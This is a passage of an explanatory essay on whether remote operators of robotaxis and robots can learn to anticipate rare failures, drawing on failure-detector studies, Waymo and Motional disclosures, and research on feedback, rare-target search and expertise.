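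Huang and colleagues tested their detector on simulated tasks that were not in its training data, using only the first quarter of each attempt. The detector scored an attempt that would fail higher than one that would succeed 71% to 76% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with 50% for guessing. So moderately strong signs of failure appear quite early.

The same detector did much worse on a real humanoid, a Unitree G1-D, which has a different body from the simulated robots. It correctly judged 6 of the robot's 12 attempts to pick up a pear and 5 of 12 with a milk carton. Either always raising the alarm or never raising it must be right for at least 6 of 12 attempts. Two rival detectors did even worse, and Huang and colleagues had not retrained theirs for the new robot, so this was a hard test. Still, the result is poor evidence that the signs carry over from simulation to a real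 kitchen.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard, counting an alarm only if it came by the time the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over. The paper's score reflects the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random from the start would score about 20.

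| Where they tested the detector | Tasks it had trained on | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 67 to 75 | 39 to 48 |
| Real robot | 48 | 26 |

Many failures on familiar tasks in simulation give signs in advance. On a new task with a real robot, the detector did only slightly better than guessing. One weakness of the study is that an AI model, Gemini, judged from video when each failure began. If Gemini tended to notice mistakes late, some alarms counted as early actually came after the failure had begun.

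The two groups also disagree about whose detector is better. When Podolinsky and colleagues ran the detector from *ActProbe* on new tasks, it scored between 14 and 30, which is close to guessing. But the two groups used different tasks and measures, and each found its own detector ahead of the other methods on most new tasks, so the numbers are best treated as rough.

Podolinsky and colleagues got their results by training only on the part of each failed attempt that came before the failure. They reasoned that a detector also trained on the aftermath would learn to recognize attempts that had already failed rather than attempts about to fail. Including the aftermath made early detection worse on their largest set of tasks. People may well have the same problem, because an operator who joins after the robot has stopped gets plenty of practice looking at failures but very little watching them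 develop.

### Knowing which failure it is

Detectors are worse at identifying what kind of failure is coming. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted failures into ten kinds, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress, and scored the detector so that each kind counted equally. On new tasks in simulation, it scored up to 79% higher than always naming the most common kind would. On new tasks with the real robot, it scored 8% higher. These are relative improvements on a low baseline. If all ten kinds occur, always naming the most common kind scores 10%, so a 79% improvement brings the score to about 18%.

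*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting failures and identifying them. On a physical robot, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures in a task involving a stove, with one false alarm. It identified the right failure in only 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score. It mainly confused failures to grasp a lid with failures to put the lid in place after grasping it.

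Those two failures need different responses, and a person with a clear view could presumably tell them apart at once, so the detectors' weakness here may not show what an operator can do. Settling the question would require knowing which response works after which sign, and this is where the research has the weakest evidence. Podolinsky and colleagues show a few examples in which pausing the robot and nudging its arm towards the target rescued the attempt, but they did not measure how often this works.

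### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

A valid sign of failure can still be wrong most of the times it appears. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of attempts that fail and 20% of attempts that succeed. If half of all attempts fail, three out of four attempts with the sign will be failures. If only 2% of all attempts fail, about 6% of attempts with the same sign will be failures.

Research robots fail often, partly because researchers choose tasks that will produce enough failures to study. A robot in commercial use should fail much less often. An operator who watched its every attempt and stepped in whenever something looked wrong would therefore mostly interrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

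Operators who wait for requests are better off, because the software has already picked out the doubtful cases. But if the software sends a request whenever a certain sign appears, every case the operator sees will have that sign, so it can't help the operator tell the cases apart. The operator has to rely on signs the software didn't use. This may be why operators are worth consulting at all, but it also means that a detector's success doesn't measure how useful the remaining signs are.

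### Whether people can see a failure coming

Detectors that read planned movements or internal states show that valid cues exist in the robot, but not that the cues are visible. Huang and colleagues say that their detector raises alarms before a failure becomes visually recognisable. If that is right, someone watching a video can't use the earliest signs.

Some signs seem to be visible. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two measures because different failures show up in different ways. One works well on tasks where the robot makes rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. The other is better at detecting when a robot retries the same action endlessly or falls back on default movements unrelated to what is in front of it. A person could notice any of these without special equipment, and might recognise them across many tasks.

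The stove experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly people react. The human operator typically stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, but may have noticed the problem immediately and waited to see whether the robot would recover. The monitor's alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, so they probably came around the moment of failure.

In a task with two cups, the monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first, because the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. A person who knows what missing a cup looks like would not need to have seen that stage before to recognize the failure.

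Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing people clips of successful and failed attempts, cut off before any mistake, and asking which ones will fail. Comparing experienced operators with newcomers would show whether the signs can be learned, and comparing both with a detector would show how many of the signs are visible. Repeating the test with the video an operator actually receives would be even better, since that video lacks some cues.

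### What gets lost on the way to the operator

A person standing beside a robot can hear a motor strain, feel the floor shake and walk round to look behind a box. A remote operator gets only what the sensors record and the company chooses to send. Motional told Senator Markey that its agents can access a car's exterior sensors and cameras, but not its interior cameras or cabin audio. That protects passengers' privacy, but it also prevents an agent from hearing a passenger shout that the car is about to hit something.

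The lens model can illustrate the loss. Suppose two unrelated signs indicate that a robot hand is about to drop a glass. One is visible and has a validity of 0.5, and the other is a slight slip that only touch can detect, with a validity of 0.6. Together they give an R_e of 0.78. Without touch, R_e is 0.5, and more practice with the video would not raise it, because the video doesn't show the slip. The accuracy of an operator with the same skill as in the earlier example would drop from 0.56 to 0.36.

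The loss is smaller if the cues overlap. When one channel is missing, the operator may still see a slip, or see the picture jolt in a collision. Karelaia and Hogarth found some overlap between cues in every field setting for which they had the information, so losing a channel may do fairly little harm in real settings.

Delay matters more for some cues than for others. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from a Motional vehicle to the agent and 80 to travel back. Nuro reported a one-way delay of 200 milliseconds. May Mobility's is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

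In 300 milliseconds, a cyclist riding at 12 mph travels about 1.6 metres. That is a serious error for someone steering the car. For someone giving advice, it is small compared with the seconds it takes to read the scene and answer, during which the cyclist may be gone altogether. Remote assistance therefore has to depend on cues that last, such as a parked van or a row of cones. Over these, a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. (Markey's office asks whether delay contributed to the school bus error, but doesn't have the answer.)

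An uneven delay could make signs of failure harder to recognize than a long but constant delay would. If every frame arrives 300 milliseconds late, the operator still sees movements at their true speed. If some frames are delayed more than others, a smooth movement may look jerky, and jerkiness is one of the few visible signs of trouble that the detector research has identified. The operator would then have to learn to tell whether the robot or the connection was causing the jerkiness.

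The link can also give operators cues that a bystander would not have. Zoox's operators can see what the car's software detects, including sounds, and its planned next action. Motional's cars send a proposed plan along with the request. If the plan is to wait behind an empty parked car, the operator can tell straight away what the software has got wrong. Companies could also pass on warnings from a detector like the one Podolinsky and colleagues built, which adds only about a tenth of a millisecond to each step on a graphics processor. They would need to test whether operators judge better with such warnings or just defer to them.

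### What a software update does to a learned sign

Valid cues must also be stable. Buildings burn in much the same way from year to year, so a fire commander's experience stays useful. A robot's software changes often, which changes how the robot fails, so an operator's experience can become outdated.

Motional's figures are the clearest public example. Help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions to about 6%, which the company attributes to better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. If all other kinds of request stayed as frequent as before, there would now be fewer than 11 requests for every 100 in 2022, and requests about obstacles would have fallen by more than 99%.

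An agent who started at Motional in 2022 would have spent most of that year dealing with obstacles, which are now a small part of the job. About 94% of today's interactions are of kinds that together made up only a tenth of the work then. The agent may still be just as skilled with obstacles but would need that skill much less often.

Other companies describe similar changes without giving figures. Waymo says that software improvements have materially reduced its rate of requests per mile, and expects this to continue. May Mobility told Markey that its rate changes continually as its technology improves, and that "past results are not indicative of future performance". The company meant this as a reason not to publish the numbers, but such continual change also makes operators' experience go out of date.

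A sign that stays but changes its meaning is worse for an operator than one that disappears. For example, a robotaxi's old software might have often frozen behind delivery vans, so operators learned that a long pause meant the car was stuck. A new version might pause in the same place because it is waiting for a gap in the traffic. The pause looks the same, and an operator who responds as before will send the car out when it has a good reason to wait.

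A 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues provides experimental evidence for this kind of harm. People made repeated decisions with advice from an AI system, and learned from the results when to trust it. An update that made the system more accurate overall could still make the person and the system do worse together, if the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to rely on the old one. The task was artificial, but approving a robotaxi's proposed route is a similar decision. An operator who has approved hundreds of good routes round parked vans has good reason to approve the next one quickly, and cannot tell from the picture whether last night's update made such routes less safe.

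Companies could reduce the harm by telling operators what has changed. Zoox says it gives its operators additional training when it updates their tools or expands its service area. A change in how the car drives seems at least as good a reason to retrain them. But engineers often can't list in advance the new mistakes a neural network will make.

### What stays the same

Most of what an operator looks at does not depend on the robot's software. Updates do not change physics, and traffic law and human behaviour change slowly. An empty driver's seat is a sign that a van is parked, whichever software version the robotaxi is running. A torn bag will spill if a robot arm lifts it again. Aurora (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when its trucks benefit from human judgment, and cones and barriers mean much the same thing from one year to the next.

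This reply works well for the scene, but less well when a company moves into a new city with different rules, or when people get used to robots and start to behave differently around them. However, these changes are gradual or easy to announce, and an operator can adjust to them.

The signs of failure in a robot's own behaviour may be more stable across software changes than they seem. Huang and colleagues trained their detector on one vision-language-action model and then applied it, without retraining, to another company's model. It rated a failing attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the type of task. That is worse than its results on the original model but better than chance. Replacing the whole model is also a bigger change than most updates. Robots that are starting to fail may hesitate and overcorrect whatever software they run.

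An operator who judges the street therefore has fairly stable cues to learn from, while one who must work out what the software has misunderstood has to keep relearning some cues. But software can learn from stable cues too. Motional says the route plans its agents review can become training data, which it intends to use to reduce the need for help.

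## How often one operator meets the same failure

Even if a sign of failure is valid, visible and stable, an operator has to see it often enough to learn it. For one operator and one type of failure, the number of chances to learn in a year is roughly:

exposure = miles per operator-year × failures of that type per mile × share of outcomes the operator learns

For robots that stay in one building, hours of operation can replace miles. Operators learn little from a case if they never hear how it ended, so the share of cases whose outcomes they find out matters.

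### The calculation for Waymo

In February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 agents were on duty at any given time and that its cars drove over four million miles a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each. Four million miles a week is 208 million a year, or about 707,000 miles for each full-time agent.

The mileage seems to have changed little since then. Waymo reported more than four million miles a week in its mid-year safety update, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) put it at 50 million a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer count of agents, so the February figures are still the best pair to use.

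No company publishes how often each type of failure happens, so the rates below are only illustrations. They assume for now that operators learn every outcome.

| One failure of this type every | Across the whole fleet | For each full-time post |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,080 a year | 7 a year |
| 1 million miles | 208 a year | 0.7 a year |
| 10 million miles | 21 a year | once in 14 years |
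| 100 million miles | 2 a year | once in 141 years |

Individual operators' experience would vary around these averages by chance. If a failure happens once per million miles, about half of the operators would not meet it in a given year, while roughly one in six would meet it at least twice. If it happens once per ten million miles, about 70% of operators who stayed for five years would never see it. If operators learned the outcome of only a quarter of their cases, each would get one useful lesson from the once-per-million-mile failure every five or six years on average.

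The calculation makes four assumptions, none of them quite right:

- Everyone works 40 hours in every week of the year. Holidays and training days would spread the same failures over more people, so each would see fewer.
- Any agent is equally likely to get any case. In fact Waymo certifies agents by type of request, and its 70 agents include the senior Event Response Team. If only a tenth of the agents took a certain type, they would see it ten times as often, which is the main attraction of specialist teams.
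- Every failure leads to a request that a person answers. Waymo's software resolves most requests before an agent replies, and some failures never produce a request at all.
- Failures arrive evenly over time.

The San Francisco blackout shows how unevenly failures can be spread. If 70 agents had shared the 1,593 long stops that day, each would have handled about 23 within 11 hours. An operator might have learned a lot from the first few and very little from the rest, since all the stops happened in one city on one day and many had the same cause. Agents who were off duty got no practice. Waymo told California's regulator that the circumstances were a new challenge for its fleet, and that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

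### Plenty of practice, but of what?

Waymo would not tell Senator Markey how often its cars ask for help, but California collects some of this information. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car over 33.3 million miles between July and September. That is about 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. If the same rate held everywhere Waymo operates, each full-time post would handle roughly 3,400 stops a year, or 13 in an eight-hour shift. California probably accounts for about two-thirds of Waymo's miles, so this estimate extends the state's rate to only the remaining third.

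The count could be too high or too low. California defines a reportable stop as one lasting at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each stop. If Hubbard's total follows California's definition, it also leaves out the quick questions that agents answer while a car is still moving or has only just stopped.

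Operators therefore seem to get a lot of practice overall, but a failure that happens once per million miles would make up only about one in 4,900 of these stops. A very experienced operator could still have no experience with that failure.

Outsiders can't tell which failures are in this position. The California Public Utilities Commission's page *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* notes that Waymo claims confidentiality for parts of its reports and that the public versions omit those fields. Waymo could do at least part of the calculation. Its letter to Markey says it already breaks down requests by city and time of day to plan staffing. Adding the type of request and the agent who answered would show how often each agent had met each kind of problem.

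### What happens when one operator covers more robots

An operator meets the same failure more often when there are more robots per operator. Waymo has about 43 cars for every agent on duty. With one car per agent, each post would cover only about 16,500 miles a year, and an agent would see a failure that happens once per million miles about once every 60 years. With 430 cars per agent, an agent would see it about seven times a year. A remote operator is thus much better placed to learn about rare failures than a person sitting in one car.

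Companies have financial reasons to give each operator more than one vehicle. *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) describes one operator per vehicle as unlikely in the long run, because the only saving over a driver in the seat would be lower wages.

But an operator has time for only so many cases. Exposure can also be written as:

exposure = cases handled per operator-year × that failure's share of all cases × share of outcomes the operator learns

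If a software update halves the number of requests per mile by removing only routine ones, each operator can cover twice as many miles and will meet rare failures twice as often. If the update halves requests of every kind, the operator can still cover twice as many miles but will meet rare failures only as often as before. If a company adds cars without reducing requests per mile, the queue of requests gets longer.

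After Motional's sharp fall in requests about obstacles, an agent who handled as many requests as before would see the other kinds about nine times as often. That looks favourable for learning, but the other kinds may include hundreds of different problems, each of them rare.

An operator who guides one humanoid at a time, as 1X's staff do, has the fewest chances to see the same failure again. Working full time, they would accumulate at most about 2,080 robot-hours a year, so they would see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours about once every five years. Operators of much less reliable robots get more practice. Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy found in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005) that ground robots used in rescue and military work typically ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. At that rate, a full-time operator would see between 100 and 350 failures a year.

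### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this trade-off between reliability and practice in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mostly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal running. But people retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. An operator who seldom intervenes has little chance to do either. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

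She also warned that the automated plants of her day were relying on a temporary advantage, because their operators had once run the same processes by hand and the next generation would not have. Some robot companies now have a similar first generation of operators. Aurora, for example, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists.

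Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested part of the argument on airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation was available. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that remote operators may retain the skill of controlling a robot better than the skill of diagnosing what is wrong with it.

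Bainbridge's operator watches one plant and rarely intervenes, whereas a Waymo agent probably intervenes many times a shift. Her argument therefore applies more to particular failures than to the job as a whole. Agents who drive to work also stay in practice at interpreting what they see on a street.

### How many examples does recognition need?

How long it takes to acquire expert intuition depends on how many patterns there are to learn. If a chess master learns 50,000 to 100,000 patterns in 10,000 hours of practice, each pattern takes only about 6 to 12 minutes. Chess takes years because it has so many patterns, not because any one of them is especially hard to learn.

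A child learning "dog" has only one category to pick up. It helps that the child already sees animals as distinct things with shapes and faces, and that an adult usually supplies the right word immediately. Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, showed adults and young children a few labelled objects and asked which others had the same name. After seeing three Dalmatians with a made-up name, people tended to apply it only to Dalmatians, but after seeing just one, they were less sure how widely it applied. Three examples were enough because people already had a good idea of which groupings made sense.

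An operator who meets a flooded street for the first time is much like the child. The operator already knows what water does to a road, and may need only one or two cases to learn how a robotaxi behaves there. A failure caused by a quirk of the software is harder to learn, because the operator has no existing categories to fit it into. At 0.7 cases a year, seeing three examples would take about four years, and the software may have changed by then.

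Experience with common cases can also mislead people about rare ones that resemble them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters at a skyscraper fire where unexpected damage had exposed the structural supports to heat. They had seen many fires but had never had the chance to learn how a building in that condition behaves.

### People miss what they seldom find

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures of everyday objects for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

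Wolfe and colleagues followed it up in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), using simulated X-rays of luggage. When weapons were rare, people could distinguish bags with weapons from bags without them just as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a weapon, so they missed more weapons and raised fewer false alarms. This adjustment is sensible if both errors are equally serious, but not if missing a weapon is far worse than checking a bag unnecessarily.

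Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) doubted that people were failing to see the targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their previous answer, and the effect disappeared. They argued that people had got into a rhythm of pressing "no" and often realised their mistake a moment too late. Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed the same correction with more difficult, luggage-like pictures, and people still missed many of the rare targets. Hasty responses therefore seem to explain the errors in easy searches but not in hard ones.

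The effect also appears among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without cancer to a clinic's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer missed 12%. An earlier study by David Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on how well radiologists told abnormal images from normal ones. The two results are compatible, because Gur's measure would not detect a change in how much evidence radiologists require before they call an image abnormal.

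The targets in these experiments were common compared with robotaxi failures. Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) studied much rarer ones in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players found more than nine in ten of the items that appeared in at least 1% of bags, but only about a quarter of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Trained staff would presumably do better, since players have little reason to be careful. But a failure that accounts for one in 4,900 stops, or about 0.02%, is even rarer than those items.

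A remote operator's work only partly resembles a search for a hidden object, because the operator is usually answering a question the car has already sent. The danger is greatest when the question looks routine but the real problem is something else. An operator who has approved hundreds of harmless paths around stopped vehicles may need more evidence than before to notice that the next path leads past a school bus.

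### People underestimate what hasn't happened to them

Rare failures also distort people's sense of risk. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues asked students to choose between options such as a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read a description of the options, while others learned about them by pressing two buttons to see sample results, as many times as they liked, before making their real choice.

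The gamble was slightly the worse choice on average, but 36% of those who read the description took it, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience. The students typically sampled each button about seven times, and someone who samples a button seven times, with a 10% chance of a loss each time, has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss.

Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. Small samples were the main cause of the difference between the two groups, but some of it remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as expected from its probability.

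Suppose that a certain way of passing a parked lorry goes wrong once in 1,000 times. After approving it 300 times, about 74% of operators would never have seen it go wrong, and they might naturally consider it safe. Even careful operators who learn well could make this mistake, because they would have too little experience to have seen the failure. An operator who had just seen it go wrong might have the opposite problem and refuse good paths for a while.

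Telling operators the actual rate should help, since people who read about a rare risk tend to give it more weight than people who know it only from experience in which it never happened. A company has the figures from its whole fleet. At 208 million miles a year, the fleet will have about 21 examples a year of a failure that a single operator meets once in 14 years. The company can also show those examples to everyone in training.

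### Do different failures have something in common?

Operators would get much more relevant experience if what they learned from one rare failure applied to others. If there were 50 such failures, each occurring once per ten million miles, an operator would meet any particular one once every 14 years. But if all 50 were versions of the same underlying mistake, the operator would meet that mistake between three and four times a year.

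Some failures may well be related in this way. A robotaxi that waits behind an empty parked car, for a statue to cross the road, or for a gate that will never open is treating something permanent as temporary. An operator who had learned this pattern might recognise it in a new situation that looked unlike any of these.

Experts in other fields do seem to recognize what problems have in common even when they look different. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics students to sort 24 problems into groups. Undergraduates put problems about sloping surfaces together, while advanced doctoral students grouped problems by the law needed to solve them, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. But the doctoral students had been taught those laws,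 and no one has yet worked out the equivalent for robot failures.

*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Shanee Honig and Tal Oron-Gilad, 2018) divides robot failures into technical failures, caused by hardware or software, and interaction failures, caused by people's mistakes, broken social norms, or the surroundings and other agents. This helps an engineer who has to find a cause, but it is less useful for an operator, because failures with the same cause can look different and need different responses, and failures with different causes can look alike. For example, a robot that has stopped may have a broken sensor or may be waiting for someone to move.

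What an operator learns to expect from one robot could also be a poor guide to the next. In Carlson and Murphy's older classification of ground robots, the parts that move or grip caused half of the failures in one set of robots, while the control system caused 54% in another.

#### Learning from varied examples

If failures share a pattern, variety should help people learn it. Michael Posner and Steven Keele (1968), in *On the Genesis of Abstract Ideas*, taught people to sort patterns of dots, each made by randomly moving the dots of a hidden original. People who practised on heavily distorted patterns took longer to learn than people who practised on slightly distorted ones, but they were better at sorting new patterns that were distorted even more heavily.

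Christopher Wahlheim, Bridgid Finn and Larry Jacoby (2012) found something similar with real birds. People who saw many different species from a family were better at identifying the family of a new species, while people who saw a few species repeatedly were better at identifying the family of those species. When the learners predicted how well they would do, they did not account for the benefit of variety, so operators may not be good judges of which practice helps them.

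In these experiments, the dot patterns in each category came from one original, and the birds in each category came from one family. Nobody has shown that rare robot failures are related this closely, and if they share no pattern, operators can't learn one just by seeing varied examples.

A single type of failure can also vary a lot. Waymo released new software after its cars drove improperly near stopped school buses in Austin. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said the software was not a total fix because each scenario with a bus is different. Expansion adds to the variety. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 American cities that keep encountering situations they are not prepared to handle.

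#### Reasoning from earlier cases

Cognitive flexibility theory tries to explain how experts cope with this sort of variety. Rand Spiro and colleagues developed it in the 1980s, largely from work on how medical students learn. It concerns ill-structured fields, where cases with the same name differ so much that a general rule is little help. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* describes the theory's claim that experts in such fields compare a new case with fragments of many old ones. Someone learning about stopped buses would therefore study many actual incidents in detail instead of memorising one definition. Commoncog adds that this method is very inefficient where a simple rule works, as it probably does for a dark traffic light.

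Jacobson and Spiro (1995) tested the approach with students who used a computer program to study how technology affects society. Students who saw cases linked in several ways remembered fewer facts than a comparison group, but applied what they had learned to new problems more successfully.

Comparing cases works only if people think of the right one. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) gave people a medical puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. Some had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting up his army and attacking along several roads. About 30% of those who had read the story solved the puzzle by themselves, compared with around 10% of those who hadn't. About three-quarters solved it when the researchers hinted that the story was relevant, which suggests that many had remembered the story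 without connecting it to the puzzle.

A remote operator with seconds to respond is unlikely to do better unless the connection comes to mind automatically. Software could supply the hint by finding similar past incidents and showing them beside the live video. That would help operators reason from incidents they never experienced, but it would be much slower than intuition.

### Sensing that nothing fits

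Klein's other answer to the problem of rare failures is that an expert needn't recognise them. In his paper with Kahneman, he argues that noticing that a situation is anomalous is itself a sign of real expertise. A good physician may realise that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness, and start a deliberate search for the cause.

Klein's best-known example, from *Sources of Power* (1998), is a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house with what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it did not respond as he expected. The living room was also too hot for a fire of that size, and too quiet. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about, and he attributed his escape to a sixth sense.

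The lieutenant needed to have seen enough ordinary kitchen fires to know how hot and loud they are and what water does to them, but he didn't need practice with hidden basement fires. If operators can detect anomalies in the same way, the experience they need comes from the 3,400 routine stops rather than the 0.7 rare failures a year. This is the strongest reason for optimism about remote operators, though we can't tell from one remembered escape how often such feelings are right.

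Routine experience builds useful expectations only if the cases vary and the operator sees what normally happens next. Without variety, an operator will treat everything slightly unusual as alarming. The lieutenant knew within seconds that the water wasn't working, while a Waymo agent who has sent a path moves on to another car.

Expertise doesn't guarantee that people notice strange things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths in lung scans, and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into one set. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 people without medical training saw it, so expertise may have helped a little. The radiologists were concentrating on a particular task, much as an operator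 does when a car sends a specific question.

Practice for this skill would therefore have to include cases where the question distracts from the real problem. It would also need odd but harmless scenes, so that operators learn which oddities matter. Live work may supply plenty of harmless oddities but, by the figures above, very few dangerous ones.

An operator who senses an anomaly also needs time to act on it. The feeling is only a sign that the usual answer may be wrong, and finding a better one takes deliberate thought or a more experienced colleague. Waymo measures its agents partly on how long they take to handle a request. That could discourage them from stopping to think, unless the company makes an exception for cases an agent finds strange.

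Some anomalies are invisible to any single operator. During the San Francisco blackout, an unusual number of cars sent requests about dark traffic lights at the same time. Each request was ordinary by itself, and an agent taking them one by one could see only a small part of the increase. Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that aren't working.

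## Whether operators find out if they were right

The estimates of how often an operator meets a failure assumed that operators learn the outcome of every case. Many operators probably learn only some of the outcomes, and even those can mislead them.

Outcome feedback, or information about what happened after a judgment, has four common faults. It can come late, be hard to interpret, or come only for some choices, and the judgment itself can cause the result that seems to confirm it. Companies partly make up for these faults with audit feedback, a reviewer's verdict on whether a judgment was correct, usually according to company rules.

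### When feedback comes late

In 2003 Todd Maddox and colleagues tested how much delaying feedback by a few seconds affects learning. People sorted simple patterns into categories, and the correct answer depended on combining two features in a way that is hard to put into words. Some people were told whether they were right after half a second, and others after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds. Another image filled the wait, to make it harder to keep picturing the pattern. According to *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning*, people became more accurate with practice when feedback came after half a second, but showed no evidence of learning when it came much later. Experiments from 2013 found that even a one-second delay was worse for learning than half a second.

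The delay did no harm when people could sort the patterns by a simple rule about one feature. A popular explanation is that people learn categories both by consciously testing rules and by unconsciously linking what they see to a response, and that only the unconscious learning needs quick feedback. If so, delayed feedback would make it harder for remote operators to acquire expert intuition, which looks much more like the unconscious kind.

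*The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge to this explanation. Earlier experiments compared a rule about one feature with a category that depended on two. When researchers made both tasks depend on two features, deferring feedback no longer affected them differently. The earlier difference may have arisen because people find two features harder than one to remember until the feedback comes.

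Outside the laboratory, people clearly learn from slow feedback. Neonatal nurses wait for blood tests, and weather forecasters wait a day. But the nurse can return to the same baby and chart when the result arrives. A Waymo agent who suggests a path around a van may be looking at another car, in another city, before the first car has passed the van. If the problem is mainly that agents forget the scene, the company could solve it by showing them the scene again with the result. If unconscious learning needs feedback within about a second, the agent would have to judge the scene again and then see the result immediately.

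### When the outcome is hard to interpret

Bad decisions about robots often end harmlessly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software release that made some cars stop for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars moved because the software calculated that they might be in the bus's way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, but no collisions, so collisions alone would not have revealed the problem.

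An operator who makes the same mistake is in a similar position, and might make it hundreds of times without ever seeing a collision.

People also tend to give themselves and others too much credit for lucky results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people in charge of an imaginary Mars rover were more willing to risk driving it through bad weather if they knew that it had come through such weather unharmed before, even if only by luck.

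The robot's own safety checks make outcomes even harder to interpret. Because a car can reject or delay unsafe advice, it may respond to a poor suggestion by waiting briefly and then getting through safely. The agent can't easily tell whether the car waited because the path was bad or because a cyclist was passing. Companies could reduce this doubt by telling agents when a car rejected their advice and why.

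### When only some choices get feedback

An operator who rejects a path never sees what would have happened on it. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth examined this problem in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978). In hiring, for example, employers learn how well the people they hired perform, but not how well the people they turned away would have done. Einhorn and Hogarth showed that a person with little or no skill at judging candidates can have an impressive record if most of the candidates are good.

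The same arithmetic applies to remote operators. Suppose two operators review the same 1,000 paths proposed by robots, 50 of which are bad, and each approves 900 and rejects 100. One chooses at random, while the other is good at spotting bad paths.

| Operator | Bad paths among the 900 approved | Bad paths among the 100 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 45 | 5 |
| Good at spotting bad paths | 10 | 40 |

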